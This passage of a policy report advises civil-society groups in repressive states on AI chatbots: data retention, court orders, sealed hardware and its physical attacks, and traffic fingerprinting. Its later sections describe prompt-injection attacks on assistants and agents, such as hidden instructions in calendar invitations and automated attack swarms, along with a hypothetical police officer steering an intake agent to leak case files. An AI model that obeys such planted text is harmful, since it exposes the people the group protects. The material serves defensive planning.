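Some errors were invented or outdated details. Six models referred a woman in Bangladesh to the same legal aid organisation and gave six different phone numbers, none of which the organisation currently lists.

The benchmark can't show how often a real tool would make errors. The researchers chose hard situations, and all the messages are in English. The judge had the full background when scoring safety, but the models had only the message, so some low scores reflect facts that a model could not have known. An organisation serving only Belarusians could give its model those facts in advance, including that the police are not a safe contact, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much that would help.

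Advisy's rule against asking for a child's country protects the child, but it means the chatbot has to answer without knowing whether the local police are safe to approach. Refusing to give country-specific legal advice and pointing to organisations on a checked list is a sensible response, but the assessment contains no test results showing how reliably the chatbot does this.

### Comparing the tool with no tool

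Suppose people send a chatbot 2,000 questions a month and 99 per cent of its answers are safe, which would be a good result on most tests. If each question comes from a different person, 20 people a month, or 240 a year, still get a dangerous answer.

The risk of exposure can be measured in the same way. At that rate, a chatbot that deletes conversations after three weeks holds records on about 1,400 people. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that someone copies them, the expected number of people exposed is 70 a year, or about six a month. With these guesses, bad advice endangers more than three times as many people as a leak does. If the chatbot keeps everything, it holds records on 72,000 people after three years, and the expected number exposed rises to 300 a month. A group that already deletes records quickly would then gain most by improving the chatbot's answers, while one that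 keeps everything should first reduce how long it stores records.

The averages don't show how each kind of harm occurs. A breach exposes everyone at once, and the group will probably hear about it eventually, but dangerous answers affect a few people at a time, and those who follow them may never be able to report back.

Without the tool, all 2,000 questions might go unanswered. Leaving leaks aside, the tool would prevent more harm than it caused if a sound answer would save more than about one asker in 100, even if everyone who received a dangerous answer acted on it and came to harm. Hardly anyone is harmed by waiting for an answer about renewing a passport. Among people whom police have summoned for the next day, the share saved by a sound answer may be far higher than 1 per cent, but the share of dangerous answers may be too, given how the models did on coercion. The rate of dangerous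 answers, taken here as 1 per cent, should therefore be estimated separately for each type of question.

The other alternative is to have people answer the questions. At 15 minutes each, 2,000 questions take 500 hours, about a month's work for three full-time staff. Few small groups can pay for that, and tired volunteers make mistakes too. If a lawyer-checked page answered half the questions, the rest would take 250 hours, and staff could reduce that further by leaving only the harmless ones to a chatbot.

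Many people whose questions go unanswered will ask a general chatbot instead. Gladstein estimates that more than a billion people use chatbots, and ChatGPT was on the allowlist when Iran began restoring access in January. Those users get the kind of advice HearsayBench measured, and their questions go to a company they may know little about. This is a good argument for a specialised tool, but the group has to show that its tool gives safer answers than the general one.

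### The case for refusing and the case against

Gladstein argues that authoritarian governments already have publicists, designers and investigators, while dissident groups usually have none. AI agents let a few people do this work in hours, for tens or hundreds of dollars, and groups that refuse them leave the advantage to the state. A text published by the Social Science Research Council, an American research body, similarly argues that democracy movements' slow adoption of AI may be widening the gap between them and their adversaries. Police can already use language models to search stolen archives, so refusing to use AI does not protect a group from such searches.

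However, small groups that adopt AI tools take on a risk they cannot assess. Members told CIVICUS that money and technical skill were the main obstacles to using AI, and a group without the skill to set up a tool also lacks the skill to check it. One respondent, whose organisation does not use AI, wrote that they knew too little about it to prevent the risks. A Ugandan organisation working on gender-based violence keeps AI out of its core programmes because the tools cannot handle its languages or context. A mistake would mostly harm the people who write to these groups, who have no say in whether a tool is used.

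Most of Gladstein's examples, such as websites, campaigns and reports, are material the group means to publish, so an early leak does little damage and an editor can catch errors first. The objections are much stronger for tools that take messages from people at risk. A group can accept both arguments by using AI for its public work and answering private questions through people and checked pages. CIVICUS's *AI and Civil Society* recommends funding, training and small models that civil society groups build themselves, which might eventually make more of the private work safe enough for AI.

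The two positions conflict over internal records such as case files, donor lists and meeting transcripts. AI could save staff the most time on these records, but they would expose everyone the group works with if others obtained them. A group that can't find out who would hold the records, and for how long, should keep them out of the AI tool.

The group should write down its decision, the date, and the conditions for reopening it. These conditions include a ban on the organisation, a change in the provider's terms, users in a new country, or a single report that someone was arrested after following the tool's advice.

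## Choosing where the model runs and what it stores

A group that decides to offer a chatbot then has to choose which computer will process people's questions. Whoever controls that computer can usually read the questions and may keep copies that a court can demand or a thief can steal. The four main options are a commercial chatbot such as ChatGPT, a cloud service on sealed hardware, a server that the group runs in another country, and an open-weight model on the user's own phone or laptop.

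Bellemans, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Right Tool for the Job* that researchers have catalogued the privacy threats from generative AI and the safeguards against them, but have not worked out in enough detail which safeguard suits which threat.

| | Commercial chatbot | Sealed cloud service | Own server abroad | Model on the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the text | The company | Nobody else, if the hardware and software hold up | The group's administrators and, with some effort, the hosting company | Anyone holding the unlocked device |
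| What it stores | Chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days more | Whatever the provider's software saves | Whatever the group decides | Chat history, unless the app keeps none |
| Whose courts can demand it | The company's, often American ones | The provider's, though there may be little to hand over | The host country's and the group's own | Those of the user's country, through the device |
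| In a shutdown | Unreachable | Unreachable | Unreachable | Works |
| On an allowlist | Works only if the state lists it | Works only if the state lists it | Almost certainly blocked | Works |
| What a seized phone shows | Every chat saved to the account | The app and any saved chats | At least the browser history | The app, the model and any saved chats |
| Quality | Best | Good, with large open-weight models | As good as the group can afford | Clearly weaker |
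| Cost of 2,000 questions a month | About 30 dollars | Probably somewhat more | About 1,800 dollars | Nothing, given a good enough phone |

These costs are based on assumed prices. If each question and answer uses 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and a provider charges five dollars per million tokens, 2,000 questions use 6 million tokens and cost 30 dollars. Renting a server GPU, the chip that runs the model, at 2.50 dollars an hour costs about 1,825 dollars for a 730-hour month, however few people use it.

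### What a commercial service keeps

OpenAI keeps a ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, then removes it from its systems within 30 days unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). Companies that build products on OpenAI's models connect through its API, and OpenAI normally keeps the text they send and receive in its logs for up to 30 days. Some business customers have a "Zero Data Retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their prompts or the answers.

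One company can still hold a conversation after a group has deleted it at another. For example, if Child Rights Connect deletes an Advisy conversation at Chatbase after three weeks, OpenAI's copy could last nine days longer, unless Chatbase has a Zero Data Retention agreement. A group should ask every company that handles the text how long it keeps it, and tell users the longest period.

Two ChatGPT users allege in a proposed class action that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Leaks are better documented than this kind of review. *Artificial Insecurity*, by the international digital rights organisation Access Now, describes a DeepSeek database containing users' chat histories that researchers found open to the public in January 2025.

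Access Now also describes browser extensions from a company called Urban Cyber Security, many of them VPNs that promised "AI protection". The extensions, which had eight million users, collected prompts and answers from AI chatbots, and the company shared the data with brokers. An extension like this can read text in the browser before it is encrypted, so it could also collect chats with a sealed service or a group's own server. Most Iranians who use circumvention tools rely on free ones, so a group should tell its users which VPN to install as well as which chatbot to use.

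### Courts and chat logs

A court can suspend a company's deletion policy. On 13 May 2025, in a copyright suit brought by the New York Times and other publishers, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). The order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to delete.

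OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025 under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A chat that someone in Minsk deleted in July 2025 could therefore still have been in storage that October, although OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open it. If the person had used a VPN server in Warsaw, OpenAI might have treated the request as European, but the order does not specify how to determine where a request came from.

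Customers with Zero Data Retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no record of their text to preserve. A tool that never saves questions is therefore safer than one that deletes them after a week. In the Belarusian bot example, a judge abroad could have stopped the seven-day deletion on the first day.

The publishers also obtained some of OpenAI's ordinary logs. On 5 January 2026, judge Sidney Stein upheld orders to hand over 20 million of them, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had offered instead to search for the conversations that involved the publishers. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI retains tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business and that those it must produce are de-identified. Identifying details may still remain in the text.

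In December 2026 a federal judge ordered the release of ChatGPT records linked to a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

#### Requests from governments

Criminal investigators can use a prompt to identify the person who entered it. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI for user data, which sought to identify a user in a child abuse investigation. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) points out that if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can probably list every account that entered it. For dissidents, the equivalent would be a list of everyone who asked about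 a particular march. OpenAI's policy requires a request to identify the accounts unambiguously, which should rule out such lists, but no one outside the company knows whether it would follow that policy under pressure.

Pfefferkorn compares these requests to geofence warrants, which demand data on every phone in an area. Geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of all warrants Google received in the United States, until Google changed how it stored location data and could no longer comply with them.

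Government requests for chat data are still few, but they are rising quickly:

| | OpenAI, July to December 2025 | OpenAI, January to June 2026 | Anthropic, July to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for content | 75 | 146 | 2 |
| Requests for other account data | 224 | 620 | 20 |
| Emergency requests | 10 | 28 | 0 |

The first column comes from OpenAI's half-yearly report, the second from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, and the third from a similar report by Anthropic, which makes Claude. In 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests it received, and Anthropic did so for both of its requests. The totals don't break requests down by country.

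Police in Minsk or Tehran would probably get little by requesting data from OpenAI. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) accepts some foreign orders directly, but only if disclosure is consistent with American law and international human rights norms. Otherwise the foreign government must go through a treaty or a similar official channel. Hong Kong is harder to predict, because its courts issue orders that look much like those of other common-law systems. Private parties can also request data in civil cases, under a process OpenAI (2026) published in April, so a hostile government could try to get an exile's chats through a lawsuit brought by someone else.

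Opening the app on a seized phone is easier for police in all four places. ChatGPT loads the account's saved history onto whatever device is logged in, so a phone bought last week can show two years of questions.

### How sealed hardware works

Confidential computing uses processors that keep data encrypted in memory while a program works on it, so that the company running the server can't read it. Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026), in *πCreds*, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describe the main parts. For a chatbot, they fit together like this:

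1. The server starts a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the operator's software never holds. The GPU starts in a matching mode and encrypts its link to the processor.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer built in. The GPU supplies a signed report of its own.
3. The user's app checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. This check is called attestation.
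4. The app encrypts the question with a key that only the sealed machine can undo. The model reads the question and writes the answer inside, and the answer travels back encrypted.

Activists can already use such services. Access Now names Maple and Confer, an assistant launched by Moxie Marlinspike, who co-wrote Signal's encryption protocol. The Human Rights Foundation recommends Maple in *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #7* (2026), which says people can create an anonymous account and describes the encryption as end to end. Only the people in a Signal chat hold the keys, whereas a sealed chatbot also decrypts the text on a machine in a data centre, so its promise of privacy depends on that machine.

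#### What users still have to trust

The whole check depends on the chipmaker's signature. The fingerprint then proves which software is running, but not that the software is harmless. A program that logged every question would pass if it matched the published version, so someone competent has to read the source code. A fake app could skip the check, and few users would notice.

The check may also depend on the cloud company. Breckenridge and colleagues built their prototype on Google's cloud, where the user gets a statement signed by Google instead of the hardware's own signature. They also assume that no attacker can physically touch the server.

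Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 show how much depends on that assumption. Server chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled text. Intel's older PC chips had stronger protection for only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel gave it up to cover a terabyte. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and records the data passing between them. When Intel's signing program used its secret key, it looked up values in a small table. The researchers recognised each lookup by its scrambled text and worked out the key from the sequence.

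With that key, the researchers could make any computer pass as a sealed Intel machine. They also presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own, and ran the front end of a chatbot with no protection while it passed Nvidia's check. They built their device from second-hand parts for under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of equipment. They also extracted signing keys from a program on AMD's newest server chips.

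Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption with an update, and neither company promises that its chips will stop physical attacks. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, lists two more attacks, BadRAM (2025) and Battering RAM (2026). Both exploit memory aliasing, where two addresses lead to the same place in memory.

Some attacks need no physical access. Breckenridge and colleagues cite attacks that recovered secrets by counting a sealed machine's instructions, and others that forged AMD's attestation. They recommend rejecting machines that run old versions or have risky features switched on.

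A sealed service in a reputable data centre, in Frankfurt for example, is still a large improvement on an ordinary chatbot. It protects the text from curious employees, most break-ins and court orders for logs, provided the software saves nothing. It gives little protection if the hosting company is willing to help the state, so a provider should disclose which company runs its machines and where.

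The effect on speed is modest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts it at under 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and near zero for one with 70 billion. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured larger drops, of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, in total output on one GPU, probably because the test pushed the GPU to its limit. At those rates, a busy service would need 22 to 27 per cent more GPU time for the same work.

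### A server the group runs abroad

A group that runs its own server can choose the model, the country and what to save. Proton VPN's experience suggests how much the choice of what to save matters. According to CyberInsider, the Swiss service has received 458 binding legal orders since 2017, all seeking to identify users of a particular server at a particular time, and has disclosed nothing because it keeps no logs that could identify them. Chatbots are harder to run without such logs because the software around them tends to save text by default.

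The group would have to find every place where text or identities are stored. Web servers usually record each visitor's address and the time by default. Error reports may contain the question that caused the error, and backups copy everything. Many chatbots also store questions as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text so that software can search it. Bellemans and colleagues warn that someone with access to embeddings can recover personal data from them, so embeddings need the same protection as the questions.

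Daily counts of questions by topic are usually enough to run the service. If staff need examples, they can ask a few users for permission and delete everything else as soon as the answer is sent.

The group's administrators can read whatever the server handles, so a captured administrator is as dangerous here as in Belarus. Running the group's server on rented sealed hardware would remove much of that access, though anyone who can change the software could still change what it saves.

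A server with one public address is also easy to block, and copies at new addresses may not last. Roskomnadzor has budgeted 2.27 billion roubles (29 million dollars) for an AI system that, according to analysts quoted by the Human Rights Foundation, will block mirror sites at once and identify the people who make them. The group should register and pay for the server in ways that can't be traced to anyone inside the country.

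### A model on the user's own device

A model on the device needs no connection and sends no text to anyone. The main limit is memory, since the whole model usually has to fit in it. A model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter, the precision at which developers commonly release models. Cutting the precision to 4 bits reduces this to 4 GB but makes the answers slightly worse.

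The conversation takes memory too. In Meta's Llama 3 model of this size, each token adds about 131 kilobytes (32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 sets × 2 bytes), so 4,000 tokens take another half a gigabyte. Persian and Belarusian words usually split into more tokens than English ones, so conversations in those languages fill the memory sooner.

Many of the cheaper Android phones common in Iran, Russia and Belarus have 4 to 8 GB of memory. Newer iPhones and expensive Android phones, which are more common in Hong Kong, have 8 to 12 GB. These figures are rough, so a group should ask its own users which phones they have. The next table assumes the system and other apps take 3 GB and leaves some room for the conversation.

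| Phone's memory | Left for the model | Largest practical model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GB | 1 GB | About 1 billion parameters (0.5 GB) |
| 6 GB | 3 GB | About 4 billion (2 GB) |
| 8 GB | 5 GB | About 8 billion (4 GB) |
| 12 GB | 9 GB | About 14 billion (7 GB) |

Many people at risk could therefore run only a very small model. In HearsayBench's tests of advice, GPT-OSS-120B, which needs about 60 GB at 4 bits, gave much less safe advice than the strongest models. An 8-billion-parameter model is a fifteenth the size. Newer small models sometimes beat older large ones, but a group has no good reason to expect safe legal advice from a model that runs on a phone.

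The gap is probably wider in Persian than in English, and wider still in Belarusian and written Cantonese, which make up much less of the text that models learn from. Researchers have not measured these differences well for models of this size. Apertus, an open model from Swiss universities, was trained on more than 1,800 languages and dialects, according to Hsu (2025), in *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #4*. Its 8-billion-parameter version would fit on a better phone, but training on a language does not guarantee good answers in it.

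Hong Kong users have a further problem, because some of the strongest small models in Chinese come from Chinese companies. According to the Human Rights Foundation, researchers at the China Media Project found that Alibaba's Qwen models had instructions to portray China's human rights record positively. Hsu cites a Washington Post investigation in which DeepSeek wrote code with major security flaws for projects linked to Tibet or Taiwan.

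Small models are more useful for working on text the user already has, because the user can check the result against the original. Voxtral Realtime, from the French company Mistral, transcribes speech offline, so someone recording testimony would not have to upload the audio. A laptop with 16 GB of memory has room for the smaller version of gpt-oss, which has about 21 billion parameters and takes about 10.5 GB at 4 bits. Ollama, a free program that Hsu's newsletter recommends to activists, runs such models on a computer.

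The model file has to be on the device before the shutdown. In June 2025, Psiphon's users in Iran transferred about 220 megabytes each, so a 4 GB model would have needed about 18 times the average user's data. Helpers can pass the file on by memory card, but people will then be installing software from strangers. The Human Rights Foundation describes a hacking campaign that hid malware in files disguised as lists of people killed in the January protests. The security firm HarfangLab linked the campaign to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A group could publish a fingerprint of the genuine file so that helpers can check their copies against it.

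Police who seize a device get the app and any saved chats, and they may be able to recover deleted ones. In Belarus, an app that carries a banned organisation's name or guidance could itself be evidence. A general-purpose app with no saved history gives police much less evidence.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

Unless the model runs on the user's device, data has to travel over a network, and encryption doesn't hide the data's size and timing. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how much a network observer could learn from size and timing alone. They studied AI agents, which search the web, run code or create images while they work. Each of these actions produces its own pattern of pauses and bursts in the traffic.

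The researchers prompted 50 agents to do the tasks each was built for and recorded the encrypted traffic. They cut the recordings into short time slices, counted the packets and bytes in each, and trained a neural network called AgentPrint on the counts. It told five kinds of behaviour apart with 94.1 per cent accuracy. It identified the agent with 86.7 per cent accuracy and an F1 score of 0.866 (F1 combines missed and false identifications, and 1 is perfect). When the traffic included agents absent from the training data, the median F1 score stayed above 0.80.

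They then tried to infer each person's occupation from the agents that person used. They sorted occupations into 12 groups and counted the inference as correct if the right group was among their top three guesses.

| People tested | Top-three accuracy |
|---|---|
| 3,306 simulated users in occupations where AI is most useful | 73.9 per cent |
| 5,538 simulated users across all 923 occupations | 58.9 per cent |
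| 49 real people | 69.1 per cent |

Random guessing would be right about 25 per cent of the time if the groups were the same size. The test with real people was small and relied on their preferences among agents, so it is weaker evidence than the identification of agents.

Police would gain more from knowing which agent someone used. If a banned organisation runs its own agent, an internet provider that can recognise the agent's traffic can list its users without reading their messages. In Russia, the filtering boxes already score VPN traffic on packet sizes and timing. A VPN hides the destination, but most VPNs leave much of the pattern of sizes and timing intact.

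Zhang and colleagues think that a plain text chatbot reveals little beyond how long and how often someone writes. That may be too optimistic, since Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky (2024), whom they cite, describe recovering AI assistants' replies from encrypted traffic. Chatbots usually send an answer piece by piece as they write it, and the size of each piece is a clue to its text.

A group that runs its own server can remove most of that clue by sending the whole answer at once, padded to a fixed size. A 400-word answer in Persian or Belarusian takes about 6 kilobytes, so padding every answer to 16 kilobytes adds little data, even for a throttled connection. However, the user waits longer for the first word. Zhang and colleagues also suggest dummy packets and more even timing, though they have made only an initial test of these defences.

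### ChatGPT on Iran's allowlist

ChatGPT was on the allowlist Iran used when it began restoring access in late January 2026, although Telegram and Instagram stayed blocked. Filterwatch found that the list also included the programming site GitHub, Google Meet and PlayStation.

The choice makes sense for a government trying to rescue its economy without letting people organise. The communications minister said the shutdown was costing 5 trillion tomans a day and that online businesses could survive only about 20 days of it. Companies and programmers use ChatGPT for work, but it is poorly suited to planning a march because it mostly connects one person to a machine. Filterwatch interprets the list as a compromise that restored business services and kept social media under control.

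ChatGPT's place on the list does not show that it was safe to use. The filter could still detect which connections went to it and when. Officials could already identify the merchants who used the Tehran Chamber of Commerce's connection, and they could also tie each session to a room because the connection worked only in designated parts of the building. Anyone who took a merchant's phone could read the merchant's questions to ChatGPT.

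The allowlist, which Aceto and colleagues date from 26 January, also lasted only until 28 February, when the 88-day cut began. A group that had moved its users from Telegram to a ChatGPT-based tool in January would have had about a month of service.

The company that runs a model may block users even where the state does not. As of 2025, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Iran, Russia, Belarus or Hong Kong, so people there generally needed a VPN or a foreign account to use it.

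A state can also seek a version of the chatbot that suits it. According to the Human Rights Foundation, OpenAI is reportedly in talks with a company in the United Arab Emirates about a ChatGPT that follows local censorship rules. A chatbot on Russia's allowlist would generally need servers in the country, so the FSB could demand its logs.

### Matching the arrangement to the task

Groups can use different setups for different work. A commercial chatbot is good enough for a campaign text that the group will publish next week. For case files, an office abroad can run a model on its own computer, which has more memory than a phone. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with about 40 billion parameters takes up 20 GB and fits on a laptop with 32 GB of memory.

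The chatbot for Belarusians whom police have summoned has to give good answers, and contacting it may be a crime. The best fit is therefore a large open-weight model on sealed hardware that the group controls abroad, with no accounts and no saved text. Users would reach it through a VPN and a private browser window. This setup would cost far more than a commercial service, and someone would have to maintain it. A group that can't pay for that should offer the checked web page without the chatbot.

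Where a shutdown is likely, as in Iran, written guidance should be on people's phones first. A 200-page guide in Persian takes about 1.2 megabytes as plain text. It fits on any phone, and a helper can pass it on by Bluetooth in under a minute.

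## Limiting what an AI agent can read and do

Sealed hardware and short retention periods keep messages away from people outside the group, but they don't restrain an AI agent that the group has allowed into its mailbox and case files. An outsider who misleads the agent can use its tools, however secure the server is.

### The powers an agent holds

An agent that sorts incoming messages has to read all of them. To search case files, it needs a login that opens them, and if it also answers people, it can write in the group's name. A Telegram administrator has the same powers, so the agent is just as valuable to police.

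A group can give an AI agent broad access without noticing. The quickest way to set up an agent is to connect it to a staff member's account, which lets it open everything that person can, including forgotten folders. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, calls this the "root permission problem", according to Access Now. An agent with total access to a phone can read even end-to-end encrypted messages once the phone has decrypted them.

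An agent should therefore have its own account, a written list of what it may open and do, and named people who can revoke its access. For each permission, the group should ask how many people a police officer could expose by using it. With a separate account, the group can see in the log which actions were the agent's and can shut it out without locking out a colleague.

### Why messages from strangers are dangerous

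A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority, but models don't always do so. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in material the AI will read, and the model follows it as if it came from the operator, so the attacker doesn't need a password.

Access Now cites the programmer Simon Willison, who describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an instruction planted in the content it reads can make it send private data to an attacker. An assistant that takes in requests for legal help has all three unless the group deliberately removes one.

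Most offices can cut down on text from strangers, for example by accepting calendar invitations only from known contacts. A group that helps people at risk can't, because it has to publish its contact address and its clients are strangers, the careful ones writing from new accounts with no history. Belarusian officers have already sent false reports to opposition channels, so posing as a frightened client would be a familiar tactic for them.

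### The calendar invitations

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistant on the web, on phones and through Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. They sent the victim a calendar invitation, email or shared document with an instruction hidden in it, typically in the title. The assistant read the instruction only when the victim asked it a routine question, such as what meetings were coming up. In various tests, it then deleted an event, opened the windows of a flat, started a video stream from the victim's phone, and leaked the titles of meetings and the subject of an email.

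The study covers 14 scenarios, though it relies on an earlier demonstration for disinformation and describes a self-spreading version as an extension of the email theft. The researchers scored each threat's impact by the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects, and its likelihood by the average of six factors, such as the skill and equipment an attacker would need. They rated 73 per cent of the threats high to critical. Their list gives 10 of 14, or 71 per cent, so they probably counted the video attack twice because they had carried it out by two routes.

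Nassi and colleagues reported the threats to Google in February 2025. Google added confirmation prompts for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links and software that looks for planted instructions. The researchers then rescored the threats for an assistant with defences they had chosen, and the risk ratings fell to between very low and medium.

That improvement is an estimate, because they did not repeat the attacks against a defended assistant. They assumed an attacker would now need expertise in AI, a cluster of GPUs, inside knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. The six factors then average 1.17, just below the 1.2 limit for "unlikely". One more point on any factor would make the attacks "moderately likely" and return six of the threats, including theft of emails, to high.

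Google had already separated the assistant's parts. Only a coordinating model could start the calendar agent or the home-appliance agent, and each agent kept its working text private. But each agent passed its output to the coordinator, so the planted instruction reached the coordinator in that output. Separating agents therefore gives little protection if free text can pass between them.

### Models and defences in late 2026

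The strongest models now resist prompt injection much better. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, describes the model as the company's most robust to date on an outside prompt-injection test. People competing to trick recent Gemini models and some Claude models now almost never succeed, and attacks carried over from one large public contest work less than 1 per cent of the time.

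Automated attackers do better than people. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 cooperating AI agents search for text that would make a target model take an action unrelated to its task. They ran 100 scenarios with up to 320 tries at each. The table shows the results against their strongest attacker, which ran on Gemini 4 Argon.

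| Target model | Scenarios resisted after 150 tries | After all tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 per cent | 66 per cent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 5 per cent | 1 per cent |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |

The conditions favoured the attacker, who got a score after every try. A stranger writing to an intake address would not get that feedback. Google's researchers had also switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini. But anyone can download an open-weight model and practise attacks on it. The planted actions were harmless in themselves, so the targets could not refuse them on the grounds that they looked dangerous. An office is similar, because forwarding a file is ordinary work.

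In a smaller comparison, Kurakin and colleagues left Google's surrounding defences on and limited the attacker to 25 tries. The attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, the weakest Gemini model in the table. The defences probably helped, though the attacker was also weaker and its goals were openly malicious.

In *AutoPI* (2026), attacks written in advance and not adapted succeeded in 10.4 per cent of scenarios on the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1 per cent on Anthropic's Haiku 5.5. Repeated attempts raise success rates quickly. According to Anthropic figures cited in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 63 per cent of the time within 100 attempts.

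An agent's vulnerability to attack also depends on what it controls. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, 78.6 per cent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt without safeguards, and 57.1 per cent with them. An agent with a few defined functions is probably much safer than one that can click on anything on a screen.

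A group can't count on the agent to report an attack. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that ran 41,824 attacks on 19 models, found that models rarely refused explicitly and that filters built for chat carried over poorly to planted text. More capable models were not necessarily more robust. Firm instructions on how to treat outside text were the most effective single defence tested, though their effect on the agent's usefulness varied by model.

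These results complicate the choice of where to run the model, because a persistent attacker can nearly always steer the open-weight models that suit a private server. This matters little for a chatbot that only answers questions, since it has no files to leak. For an agent that handles case files, the group would have to choose between a commercial model whose maker can read the files and a private model that attackers can easily steer. Narrow permissions make the private model a reasonable choice, because an attacker who steers it then gains very little.

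### Four limits, in order

The group should begin by separating the part of the agent that reads strangers' messages from the part that can act. The reading part has no tools. It receives one message at a time and fills in a form whose fields accept only listed values, such as 12 topics, three levels of urgency and a language. The acting part receives the form but not the message. An instruction planted in a message can still make the reading part choose a wrong value, but the instruction itself can't reach the acting part because the form has no free-text fields. The reading part should start afresh with each message so that one message can't affect how it sorts the next.

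The agent should have access to only one case at a time. The case system has to enforce this by issuing a key that opens a single file and expires when the task is done. An instruction in the prompt to look only at the relevant file is weaker, because planted text may override it but can't give the agent a key to other files.

A person should then approve whatever leaves the system, after seeing the recipient and the exact text. Opening a web address can send information out just as an email can, which is how the calendar study's assistant leaked the meeting titles, so the agent should not browse at all while it holds a case file. If the system also asks for approval of every small internal step, people will soon approve requests without reading them.

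Finally, no device inside the country should hold a standing credential, meaning a password, key or link that keeps working until somebody cancels it. The invitation link on Polina Zyl's phone was one, and it gave access to three years of messages. A volunteer in Minsk who needs to see a file can instead ask a colleague abroad for one hour's access to it. If police seize the phone, they can open only that file, and only until the hour ends unless the phone saved a copy.

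The limits belong in this order because each one reduces what the next has to catch. A person approving an agent's messages has far fewer possible leaks to look for if the agent drafted them from a single file than if it could open everything.

### An intake assistant for a legal-aid group

A hypothetical group of Belarusian lawyers in Vilnius advises people in Belarus. They have 3,000 case files, each naming four people on average, and receive 600 requests a month. Their AI assistant reads each request, checks whether the person already has a file, drafts an answer and books a lawyer.

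An officer in Minsk might pose as the brother of a detained man and send the group a letter with an instruction planted in it for the AI assistant. In the version with broad access, the assistant runs from the office manager's account. In the version with narrow access, the group has applied the four limits, and existing clients quote a code from their lawyer.

| What the officer tries | Broad permissions | Narrow permissions |
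|---|---|---|
| Steer the model that reads the letter | It can now use every tool the manager has | It can only fill in the form wrongly |
| Find other clients | It searches 3,000 files | The acting part opens a new, empty file |
| Get the information out | It emails the results or opens a web page | A lawyer sees a draft that contains nothing about anyone else |
| Stay inside | It sets the mailbox to forward new messages | It cannot change any settings |
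| Learn whether a named person is a client | It may simply confirm this | It gives the same answer with or without a file |

Suppose the officer has a 10 per cent chance of steering the model at some point in the year. With broad permissions, success would expose 12,000 people, so the expected number exposed is 1,200. If the group bought a model ten times harder to steer, that number would fall to 120. With narrow permissions and the original model, an officer who succeeds gets no one else's file, and the group loses one appointment.

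Some attacks remain possible. Police who have seized a client's phone can write from the client's account with the correct code. The assistant would then draft an answer from that client's file, and an unsuspecting lawyer would send it. At worst this exposes the four people named in the file, and police holding the phone may already know who they are. The lawyer can lower the risk by answering only the question and leaving out names. Police can also send hundreds of fake requests to tire the lawyers out, or plant text meant to slip a bad suggestion into the draft. Only a careful reader would catch such a suggestion, so someone who knows the law should approve drafts, not just whoever is on duty.

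### Borrowing the small groups' rules

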